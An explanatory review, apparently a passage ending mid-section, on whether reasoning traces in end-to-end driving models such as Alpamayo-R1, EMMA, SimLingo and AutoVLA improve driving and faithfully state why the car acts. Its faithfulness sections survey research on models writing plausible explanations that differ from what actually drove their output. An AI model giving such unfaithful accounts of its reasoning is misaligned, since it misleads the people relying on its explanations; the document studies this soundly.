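# Chain-of-Causation reasoning in end-to-end driving models, and whether explanation text improves driving

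## What it means for a driving model to explain itself

A self-explaining driving model is a neural network that steers a car and writes, in ordinary language, a reason for what the car is about to do. Given a few seconds of camera video, it might write "slow down because the car ahead is braking" and then output a trajectory, which is the planned path as a series of future positions. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, rationale or explanation, among other names, and "reasoning trace" covers them all. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and produces text and actions. The chip maker NVIDIA has made the best-documented attempt to train a VLA on causal explanations. Its Chain of Causation format links one driving decision to the observed factors that led to it.

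We can ask whether a model's explanation text makes the car drive better, and whether the text gives the real reason for what the car did. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not settle the other.

### Learning to drive by imitation

Older self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path around them. An end-to-end driving policy replaces these modules with a single network that maps camera images and the car's recent motion directly to its future path. Most such networks learn by imitation, also called behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert driver, pair each moment's camera images with what the driver did next, and adjust the network until its output matches. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) writes this as minimising a sum of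 errors, Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ). Here oᵢ is the observation, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "turn left", aᵢ is the recorded action, and π is the network. The error ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the recorded action, and the sum has no term for why the driver acted.

The sum also counts every recorded moment equally, and most moments on the road are uneventful. Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. They found that performance can fall as engineers add data, because the common behaviours accumulate faster than the unusual ones. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult scenes, has 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all, showing situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If that figure is taken as a share of driving time, 1,000 hours of ordinary recordings contain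 less than 20 minutes of such situations.

Another difficulty is distributional shift. The training data contain only situations that a competent driver got into. When the network drives, its small errors carry the car into positions that no driver in the data reached, so it has no example to follow.

### Causal confusion

A model can also learn the wrong rule by imitating good driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Some invented numbers show how training can favour the wrong rule. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. The light is already on in 29 of the 30 braking frames. A network with the rule "brake if the light is on" gets the first frame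 wrong, and one more when the driver releases the pedal, but matches the driver everywhere else. The rule "brake if someone is in the road" is much harder to learn from pixels and scores barely better.

A network that has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on fails to brake on the road, because the light comes on only when the network itself presses the pedal. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked can't rely on the light, so it responds to the pedestrian instead. Researchers call the first network's failure causal confusion, which means that the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. According to de Haan and colleagues, the telltale sign of causal confusion is that more information makes the driving worse.

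The brake light is a thought experiment, but the car's own past movement can mislead a network in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues of two otherwise identical driving networks in the video game *GTA V*, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but drove worse, scoring 145 against 269 for distance and 6.5 against 3.4 for collisions, although the collision figures varied widely. Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this failure that they call the inertia problem. A car standing at a red light nearly always stays still in the next frame, so the network learns that low speed predicts no acceleration, and then fails to pull away when it should. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation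 Histories* (2020) addresses the general form of the problem, in which the misleading cue is the previous action.

Driving VLAs commonly take ego history, the car's own recent positions and speeds, as input, so the temptation is still there. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, point to studies in which models reached competitive benchmark results from the car's own state and navigation signals alone, with no visual input. (NVIDIA also uses "causal confusion" for a fault in labels: an explanation that cites an event later in the video, which the model could not have observed.)

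### Scoring a driving model

The usual measure of a plan is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between two trajectories, normally the planned and the recorded one. For example, a recorded car slows behind a parked van and has travelled 10, 18 and 24 metres after one, two and three seconds. A plan that puts it at 10, 19 and 27 metres is off by 0, 1 and 3 metres, so its ADE is about 1.33 metres.

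Many models can produce several plans for the same scene, and researchers often report minADE6, the error of the best of six plans. If six plans have ADEs of 1.33, 0.40, 2.10, 1.75, 3.00 and 0.90 metres, minADE6 is 0.40. This can understate the error of the plan a car would follow, because the car must choose one plan without the recording that shows which was best. The half-billion-parameter models in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced Chain of Causation, have minADE6 values of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 metres over six seconds on the company's main test set.

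Both scores come from open-loop tests, which compare the model's plan with a recorded drive without letting the model control the car. Such a test can penalise a safe plan. If the recorded driver steered around a cyclist and the model plans to wait behind, the two paths may end up many metres apart. Meanwhile, a dangerous plan that stays 0.3 metres closer to the cyclist than the recorded path has an ADE of only 0.3 metres. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* scores plans by human raters' preferences, since more than one manoeuvre can be right.

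In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes what the cameras show next. Suppose a model drifts 10 centimetres to the left with every decision and never corrects. An open-loop test returns the car to the recorded path each time, so the measured error stays at 10 centimetres, but in a closed-loop test the car is two metres off course after 20 decisions. Researchers score closed-loop tests by counting events such as collisions and departures from the road, or by measuring the distance driven between them. Simulators also have limitations. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim, for instance, other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does.

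Causal confusion is one reason the difference matters. The brake-light network would easily pass an open-loop test, because the recording already shows the brake light. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused agents in general as having low open-loop error but performing poorly once they are in control.

### Why causal text might help

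A trajectory tells a driving model little about why the driver acted. The same braking curve fits a red light, a stopped lorry or a child at the kerb, and a network trained by imitation has to work out which one mattered. A written label narrows the possibilities. If the label reads "stop for the pedestrian", a network that looks only at the brake light will get the path right but the explanation wrong, and training will penalise the error. But the label may not change how the network drives, because it could learn to use the pedestrian to write its explanation while still relying on the brake light to decide when to stop.

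Writing an explanation also gives the model more computation to use. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each token takes another pass through the network, and later output can draw on what came before. NVIDIA's engineers cite the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by writing at length first. Text may also help a driving model use general knowledge. A VLA usually starts from a model trained on a great deal of text and images, and it may have learned what flashing lights on a school bus mean even if its driving data hardly include one. Finally, an engineer can read the explanation after an incident, and software could check it against the planned path before the car moves.

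There are also reasons to doubt that explanation text improves driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 171 papers by NVIDIA researchers, observes that similarity in language differs from similarity in action, since a trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in language but call for the same swerve. Generating text also takes time, and a moving car may need to act before the text is finished.

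Oh and Lee warn that language may move a shortcut from images to wording without removing it. They trained five vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed, with and without a step of counterfactual reasoning about what would have prevented the accident. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reasoning step raised accuracy from 21.7% to 45.7% on scenes that called for a stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% on scenes that called for keeping speed, because the model had become more cautious in general. Masking the cause of the accident in the video changed decisions about as often as masking an irrelevant object. Their main tests used accident footage and three coarse labels, so the results do not show that every kind of causal text fails in ordinary driving.

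Text enters training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates labelled examples, here a reasoning trace followed by a trajectory. The training objective raises the probability of the pair given the scene, and that probability splits into two factors:

π(text, trajectory | scene) = π(text | scene) × π(trajectory | scene, text)

The last factor lets the trajectory depend on the text but does not force it to. If the scene alone is enough to predict the trajectory, the model can score well while ignoring its explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* lists related limits of SFT: the model may copy errors in the labels, memorise stock explanations, name causes that are not in the scene, or write an explanation that contradicts its trajectory.

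In reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training, the model produces several answers to the same scene, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, the usual algorithm, compares each answer with the group's average. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, so four answers with scores of 1, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3 and advantages of −2, 0, +1 and +1. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version. If the scoring rule grades only the driving path, the model has no direct incentive to explain its driving truthfully.

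### Three claims in one

People who recommend reasoning traces for driving often make three claims at once, and each needs its own test.

Explanation text may help as a training label. Researchers can test this by training two models on the same scenes, one with the text and one without, and comparing how they drive. Tang and colleagues note that text may be most useful as a scaffold that the model can drop once it has learned. A car trained this way might drive better without giving its passengers any explanation.

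Text may also help when the model writes it while driving. This can be tested by comparing the same trained model with its writing switched on and off. If it drives better with writing on, the improvement could still come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which language models solved algorithmic tasks with filler tokens in place of reasoning steps.

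The remaining claim is that people can learn from the text why the car acted. Driving scores cannot test this, because a model might give either its real reasons or plausible false ones, however well it drives.

### What happens if someone edits the text

A text intervention tests whether a reasoning trace affects driving. Researchers replace the trace, hold all other inputs fixed, and see whether the trajectory changes, much as one could switch on the brake light by hand to see whether it makes the driver brake. The expected result depends on how scene, text and action are connected. Bao and colleagues describe the possible connections for language models, and their description also applies to driving.

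In a causal chain, the scene determines the text and the text determines the action. Changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "keep speed, the road is clear" should make the car keep its speed, even though the pedestrian is still in the images. With a common cause, the scene produces the text and the action separately, so the same edit does nothing. The original text may still have matched the manoeuvre perfectly, because both came from the same images. In a mixture, the action depends on both the scene and the text, and the edit moves the trajectory part of the way or only in some scenes.

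A single model can follow different structures on different tasks. Bao and colleagues corrupted the written working of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On school-level word problems, its accuracy fell from 74% to 2%, as expected if the structure is a chain. On long additions, its accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%, because the answers did not come from the written working. A misleading hint in the instructions cut accuracy on the additions to 23%.

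For driving, a pure chain is neither likely nor desirable. "Slow down for the car ahead" contains no distances, so the planner has to get those from the scene. In Alpamayo-R1, the component that computes the trajectory receives the images, the ego history and the text together, a design that permits any of the three structures. Always following the text could also be unsafe. If the model generates "the road is clear" when its cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text, but doing so also shows that the text did not determine the trajectory in that scene.

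### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for describing a model's explanations come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. Training a text generator on human explanations pushes it toward plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it to make a decision. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

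Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Human-written reference answers fail too, because they record what the model should have considered rather than what it did consider. By this standard, grading a driving model's sentences against human-written ones measures plausibility, however careful the graders are. Since any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, instead of requiring it to be perfectly faithful.

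Many driving studies measure reasoning-action consistency, which is agreement between the manoeuvre in the text and the trajectory. Consistency is easier to measure than faithfulness, and is necessary for it but not sufficient. For example, a model might brake because the car's speed was already falling, but output "slowing for the pedestrian" because a pedestrian is in view. That explanation is plausible and consistent with the braking, but it names the wrong cause. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions: the trajectory has to follow the text, and the text has to track the causes that actually produce the trajectory. A model that describes a pedestrian who isn't there and then stops for them meets only the first condition.

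Research on language models gives reason for caution. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open models and judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and answer were inconsistent. Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness, and adding RL after SFT could reduce it. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that RL with checkable answers moves models towards a causal chain, in which the answer depends on the reasoning text, while imitating another model's reasoning does not. *Correlation or Causation* tests only for this dependence, whereas *RFEval* also requires the whole output to be coherent, so their results conflict less than they seem to. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity long before the text revealed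 it on easy recall questions, but much less so on hard ones. If routine driving resembles the easy questions, traces written on an empty road may be the least informative, but this is a guess from text-only tasks.

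## Human-written explanations in BDD-X and BDD-OIA

Before language models could write believable driving explanations, researchers had to collect them from people. Two datasets from that period shaped later work. In the BDD-X study (2018), researchers tried to tie a network's explanations to the parts of the image that the network used for driving. The BDD-OIA study (2020) tested whether a network makes better driving decisions if it also learns to predict the reasons for them.

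### How people wrote the BDD-X explanations

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) present Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving in the United States. The videos are about 40 seconds each and total more than 77 hours. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only people who knew US driving rules and passed a qualification test.

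Each BDD-X worker watched a video as if they were a driving instructor and marked when each action began and ended. In separate boxes, they wrote what the driver did, such as "The car is moving into the left lane", and why, such as "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The workers produced over 26,000 of these pairs, three or four per video.

The workers could see the street but did not know what the driver was thinking. If a driver slowed beside a parked van to look for a house number, a worker might reasonably write that the van was blocking the lane. The workers could also rewind and fast-forward the video, so they could have cited something the driver had not yet seen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are often an observer's rationalisations, but argue that the visible evidence still reveals the typical causes of driving behaviour, as when a right-turn sign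 explains a right turn.

To check the labels, two workers annotated each of 998 videos, and their wording was compared using CIDEr, a score for overlapping phrases that gives more weight to rare ones. In 165 intervals, both workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.72 against each other. A reason copied from a different video with the same action scored 136.72. Someone who knew only that the car had stopped could therefore get about two thirds of the score by writing a common reason for stopping. The rest of the agreement depends on the scene, but both workers could still be wrong about why the driver acted.

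### Tying the text to the controller

The BDD-X model has a controller, which predicts the car's acceleration and change of course, and a text generator, which produces the description and the reason. The controller splits the image into a grid of 240 regions and computes features xᵢ for each. It gives each region a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum y = Σ αᵢxᵢ. This weighting is called attention, and a map of the weights shows which regions contribute most to the sum.

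Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) had made a similar distinction for image classifiers in *Generating Visual Explanations*. If a network labels a bird a western grebe, an introspective explanation might be that a certain filter in the network was highly active, while a justification might be that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications, which they thought more useful to non-experts.

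For BDD-X, an introspective explanation is one whose text generator shares the controller's attention. Kim and colleagues built two versions. With strong alignment, the generator reuses the controller's attention map. With weak alignment, it computes its own map, and training penalises the difference between the two maps:

penalty = λ Σ αᵢᶜ (log αᵢᶜ − log αᵢᵍ)

Here αᵢᶜ is the controller's weight for a region, αᵢᵍ is the generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller puts 80% of its weight on a traffic light and 20% on the car ahead. If the generator splits its weight evenly, the sum is about 0.19. If it puts 10% on the light and 90% on the car, the sum is about 1.36. The rationalising version has its own map and no penalty, but it still receives the controller's predicted acceleration and course, so its text can fit the manoeuvre without drawing on the parts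 of the image the controller used.

In one example, the controller's attention was on the vehicle ahead. The aligned models produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising model produced "because it's turning to the right".

Kim and colleagues then asked three human judges to rate explanations for 250 randomly chosen video intervals, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges did. By this measure, 66.0% of explanations were correct with weak alignment, 64.0% with rationalisation and 62.4% with strong alignment. The sampling error on each percentage is about three points, so these ratings are little evidence that alignment made explanations better or worse. All three versions described the action correctly much more often, 90.8% to 93.5% of the time.

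Automatic scoring favoured alignment more clearly. All six aligned versions that Kim and colleagues tested matched the workers' reasons better than the rationalising version did. The best aligned version scored 69.52 on a variant of CIDEr, compared with 61.99 for the rationalising version. But both evaluations measure only plausibility, since neither tested whether an explanation matched what caused the controller's output.

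The experiment could not show that text improves driving, because Kim and colleagues trained and froze the controller before training the explanation generator. They did find a small trade-off when they concentrated the controller's attention on fewer regions. The explanations improved, but the setting that gave the best text raised the average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

### Shared attention and shared causes

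A region of the image can have a high attention weight and still make no difference to the output. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested this on an earlier controller that predicted steering. They blacked out the areas highlighted on the attention map one at a time and measured whether the predictions got worse. In two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the highlighted areas were spurious. For BDD-X, Kim and colleagues left the removal of spurious areas to future work, so their aligned generator could have named an object that was prominent on the attention map but had no effect on the car.

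The attention map also covers only the image, while the BDD-X controller receives the car's recent motion and navigation information as well as video. If the controller slows the car because its speed was already falling, the map cannot show that. A comparable attention model with only a single frame had an average acceleration error of 6.87 m/s², against 2.29 m/s² for the controller with four frames and these extra inputs. Because the number of frames also differs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the motion data.

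Even when the maps match, the two networks may use different information from the same region. If a pedestrian stands beneath a traffic light, the controller could respond to the light while the generator describes the pedestrian.

Closer alignment can also make an explanation less convincing. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have scored lower because a controller's attention map can include places where a stop sign could have been. An empty street corner may affect the controller's decision, but people rarely mention such things when they explain their driving, so a generator trained on their sentences has few examples to learn from.

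### Whether explanations improved decisions in BDD-OIA

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset that uses a fixed list of explanations instead of free text. OIA stands for "object induced actions". The researchers selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each clip with the possible actions and the reasons, choosing from four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and 21 explanations such as "Traffic light is green".

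Their network takes only the last frame of a clip. An object detector proposes objects, a selector keeps the ten most relevant, and the network combines these with features of the whole scene to predict both sets of labels. The training loss is

L = L_A + λL_E

where L_A is the error on the actions, L_E is the error on the explanations, and λ is the weight on explanations. At λ = 0 the network learns actions alone. Xu and colleagues trained it with several values of λ and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the network finds. A perfect score is 1.

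| Weight on explanations (λ) | Forward | Stop or slow | Left | Right | Overall action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.696 |
| 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.709 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

Learning explanations raised the overall action score from 0.675 to 0.734. Most of the improvement came from left turns and lane changes, which had fewer examples than going forward or stopping. The score rose with each increase in the weight given to explanations, so a finite weight higher than those tested might have raised it further. The explanations remained poor, with an F1 of 0.422, hardly better than the 0.418 of a network trained on explanations alone.

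Xu and colleagues believed this was the first demonstration that explanations can improve a deep learning system's performance. They attributed the improvement to the causal information in the labels. Their result is early evidence for the benefit, described above, of using explanations as training labels.

The experiment doesn't show that the causal content of the labels produced the gain. Each image came with 21 extra labels, and learning to recognise traffic lights and lane markings might help even if nobody presented them as reasons. A comparison with the same number of labels about irrelevant parts of the scene would test whether the causal content mattered. The same pool of workers labelled both actions and explanations, so a worker who thought the light was green would probably tick both "move forward" and "Traffic light is green". The explanations may therefore have helped the network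 to predict the workers' judgements as well as the right action.

The network labeled still images rather than driving. It did not plan a trajectory, and its mistakes did not affect the images it received next. It computes actions and explanations in parallel from the same scene features, so editing an explanation would not change the action.

### Right action, wrong reason

Later studies used BDD-OIA to examine networks in which the action does depend on the explanation. These networks first identify concepts such as "red light" or "pedestrian", then apply fixed rules such as "if there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) showed how such a network can learn what they call a reasoning shortcut. It can choose the right action every time in training while classifying pedestrians as red lights, because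 both concepts lead to "stop" and the action labels therefore never expose the mistake.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) lists this confusion among the common shortcuts on BDD-OIA. It also includes a simulated test in which an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights could then treat a person in the road as something it may drive past.

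Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that one standard network of this type had an F1 of just 0.08 for the concepts in BDD-OIA. They labelled 126 images to use as reference examples and raised the F1 to 0.16, but results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. Editing the concepts in these networks can change the action, which is the dependence that a text intervention tests for, but the word attached to a concept may still be wrong.

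Xu and colleagues trained their network directly on explanation labels, which should make such confusions less likely to the extent that the labels are correct. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example from BDD-OIA in which the label reads "Traffic light is green" although the image shows no traffic light. This may be because workers labelled whole clips but the network received only the last frame, and the car may have passed the light by then.

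### Getting closer to the driver's reasons

BDD-OIA partly avoids the problem of guessing at a driver's reasons, because its labels record which actions a driver could take, whether or not the driver took them. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately, noting that a driver who goes straight may not have wanted to turn. When they took labels from the cars' motion sensors instead, only 111 of 11,236 training images showed the driver going left, and the network's F1 for that action was 0.133.

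Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, object that BDD-X gives no insight into the driver's real decision-making. They instead used 9.5 hours of London driving in which the driver commented aloud, and annotators combined this commentary with their own judgement to mark which road users had influenced the driver. When they retrained a version of the BDD-X model, its reasons scored 41.11% on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences, against 0.33% on BDD-X. But the London explanations use only 34 different words and fixed sentence patterns, which are much easier to match, so the scores do not show that live commentary makes better training data.

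Kim and colleagues had suggested using the driver's gaze. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) describes how annotators of the DAAD-X dataset used eye-tracking data to help them choose reasons for a manoeuvre. Gaze rules out some guesses, since a driver who never looked towards a cyclist probably didn't brake for one, but people also look at many things that don't change their driving.

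Even a perfect record of the driver's reasons would not explain why a network trained to copy the driving acts as it does. Kim and colleagues note that nobody can collect human explanations of what a controller was "thinking".

BDD-X is still in use, and *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for explainable automated vehicles. But driving VLAs have replaced the small networks that Kim, Xu and their colleagues built, and these VLAs are often trained on explanations written by other models.

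## Reasoning before the trajectory in EMMA, SimLingo, AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 compared driving VLAs with and without a reasoning trace. Waymo's EMMA planned more accurately with the trace, while Wayve's SimLingo drove about equally well either way. For AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive, the benefit depended on the amount of training data, the difficulty of the scene, and whether the model had been trained with RL.

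Most of these comparisons are between two separately trained models, one trained with reasoning traces and one without, so they do not separate the effect of training on the text from the effect of generating it while driving.

### Which parts of the trace helped EMMA

Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, adapted a small version of Google's Gemini to drive. The model receives camera images, a route command and the car's past positions, and it writes future positions as text. Its reasoning trace has four parts:

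- The scene description covers the weather, the time of day and the type of road.
- The critical objects are those that could affect the car, with coordinates, such as "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]".
- The behaviour description covers what those objects are doing and may do next, such as a pedestrian who may be about to cross.
- The driving decision is one of 12 meta-actions, which are short labels for a movement with no reason attached, such as keeping the current low speed.

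These training traces were generated automatically. Perception software identified the objects, Gemini described the scene and the objects' behaviour, and a simple program inferred the driving decision from the path the recorded car then took. Hwang and colleagues trained versions of EMMA on different parts of the trace and compared their planning with that of a version trained without it.

| Parts of the trace | Improvement in planning |
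|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
| Driving decision | 3.0% |
| Critical objects and driving decision | 5.7% |
| Critical objects, driving decision and behaviour description | 6.7% |

Scene description alone added nothing. Hwang and colleagues attribute the 6.7% gain to all the elements combined, but the version that achieved it left out scene description. They did not test behaviour description alone.

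The driving decision improved results more than any other single part of the trace, but it contains no reason. It is a coarse summary of the path that the model must then produce in detail, so it may help by splitting one hard prediction into a rough choice and a refinement. Using the objects and the decision together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because a decision is easier to predict once the model has located the objects that affect it. But the trace does not have to state which object led to the decision. EMMA is therefore evidence that text closely describing the driving task helps, but only weak evidence that causal explanation does.

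Hwang and colleagues also found no significant difference between having EMMA write the text before the trajectory and after it. EMMA generates its output in order, so a trajectory written first cannot depend on the explanation. If the benefit is the same in that order, it comes from learning to produce the text, as in BDD-OIA, and the car does not need to write the text while driving. Hwang and colleagues suggest that EMMA could write the trajectory first and skip the text when time is short.

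The trace helped more when EMMA had more training data. With the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the trace reduced the error at five seconds by 2.5%, from 0.681 to 0.664 metres. In a version first trained on Waymo's internal collection of 24 million examples, about 50 times as many, it reduced the error by 11%, from 0.610 to 0.543 metres. These were open-loop tests, so they do not show whether the trace would reduce collisions.

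### SimLingo's commentary in closed-loop driving

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison in closed loop, using the CARLA driving simulator. Their model has about one billion parameters. It writes a commentary on what the car should do next and why, then outputs a path and speeds. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, so a car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60 out of 100.

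SimLingo's driving score was 85.07 with commentary switched on and 84.41 with it off. The share of routes completed without an infraction was 67.27% with commentary on and 64.84% with it off. The driving scores varied between training runs by 0.95 points with commentary and 1.76 without, and Renz and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement. Only 7.5% of the model's training examples from the expert driver had no language task, which if anything should have favoured the version with commentary.

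Of the four studies, only SimLingo compares the same trained model with its text on and off. Renz and colleagues also tested text as a training label. A model trained only on driving scored 84.67 and one also trained on commentary scored 84.55, so the labels made no measurable difference either.

The result is surprising because SimLingo's explanations were unusually accurate. The expert driver in its training data was a rule-based program, and Renz and colleagues took the reasons from the program's own calculations, including the object that limited its speed. The labels therefore gave the real cause, whereas the BDD-X workers had to guess why a driver slowed down. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to imitate a rule-following driver from 3.1 million images without being told the rules. Renz and colleagues suggest that reasoning may need its own training data and methods.

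### Making the trajectory depend on language

SimLingo's training also addresses the problem described earlier, that a model can ignore the text if the scene alone is enough to predict the trajectory. Renz and colleagues point out that this happens when researchers write instructions for drives that have already been recorded. If the images show a red light and the instruction is "stop", the model doesn't need the instruction to predict that the car will stop.

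SimLingo's solution, called Action Dreaming, pairs one scene with several instructions and a different trajectory for each. From a single moment in a simulated drive, the software calculates what would happen if the car sped up, slowed down, changed lanes or headed for a traffic cone, while other road users keep to their recorded paths. The images are the same each time, so the model can predict the right trajectory only by using the instruction. Some instructions are dangerous, and a switch in the prompt determines whether the model should follow them or refuse.

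This training raised the average success rate at following such instructions from about 25% to 73%. Renz and colleagues measured success from the predicted trajectories without driving them, since some would end in a crash. The training also raised the Bench2Drive score from 84.41 to 85.07, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

Action Dreaming shows that researchers can train a driving model to respond to language, but the instructions come from outside the model. SimLingo's own commentary always agreed with the expert's trajectory in training, so the model could still learn to ignore it.

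### AutoVLA and the amount of training data

In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either a trajectory alone ("fast thinking") or a reasoning trace and then a trajectory ("slow thinking"). They used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write the training traces, and told it what the driver had done so that it would explain that action instead of proposing another. Human checkers accepted 88.8% of a sample of 3,000 traces.

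Zhou and colleagues trained versions of AutoVLA on 10,000 to 185,000 examples from two collections of recorded driving, nuPlan and nuScenes. On nuPlan, training on reasoning traces did not help with fewer than 50,000 examples, but with more, the models trained on traces overtook those trained on actions alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning is hard to learn from limited data.

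On nuScenes, the improvement was slight even with the full training set. Under one scoring method, reasoning reduced the average error from 0.41 to 0.40 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.20%. Under another, the collision rate fell from 0.35% to 0.31%. Zhou and colleagues say many nuScenes scenes are too simple to need much reasoning.

The models trained with and without traces also differed in which scenes their training emphasized. Only about a quarter of the examples had a trace, and Zhou and colleagues gave those examples 40 times as much weight. This weighting could have affected how the models trained on traces drove, whatever the text contained.

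More data did not always make reasoning more useful. On WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes, reasoning raised the rater-based score of a model with only a front camera from 6.94 to 7.13 out of 10. With three cameras, it raised the score from 7.24 to 7.28. When the three-camera model had also trained on nuPlan and nuScenes, reasoning raised the score from 7.41 to 7.45 and reduced the average error at five seconds only from 3.116 to 3.115 metres.

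These results differ from EMMA's, where the benefit grew with more data. Two effects may explain the difference. A model needs many examples to learn to write useful traces, but better cameras and more driving experience may also prevent some of the mistakes that reasoning would. EMMA's internal dataset was far larger than anything available to Zhou and colleagues, so the studies do not show which effect would be stronger at a given dataset size.

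### Reinforcement learning and shorter traces

AutoVLA then went through RL on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings. NAVSIM checks a plan of a few seconds in a simulation where other road users do not react to the car. Its main score, PDMS, combines five measures:

PDMS = no collisions × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the final score by 100. A plan that leaves the road scores zero. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, which is about 0.917, or 91.7 after multiplying by 100.

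During RL, Zhou and colleagues rewarded AutoVLA for a high PDMS and penalised long reasoning traces. Its PDMS rose from 80.54 to 89.11, and its average running time fell by 66.8%. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), which introduces a competing model, lists the times as 3.95 seconds before RL and 1.31 seconds after.

Most of the time saved probably came from skipping the reasoning trace more often. AutoVLA took 1.07 seconds on average in fast mode and 10.5 seconds in slow mode. If those averages stayed the same, the overall times imply that the model reasoned in about 30% of scenes before RL and 3% after. The share after RL could be higher if the traces also became shorter. RL improved the driving while making the model write much less. This does not show that the remaining text contributed to the gain, because RL rewarded the same score that the benchmark measures, and Zhou and colleagues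 did not report a version trained by RL without reasoning.

### Choosing when to reason

In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two eight-billion-parameter models, one trained never to reason and the other always to reason, before and after RL. The AdaThinkDrive model learned to respond with and without reasoning, and then learned to choose between the two.

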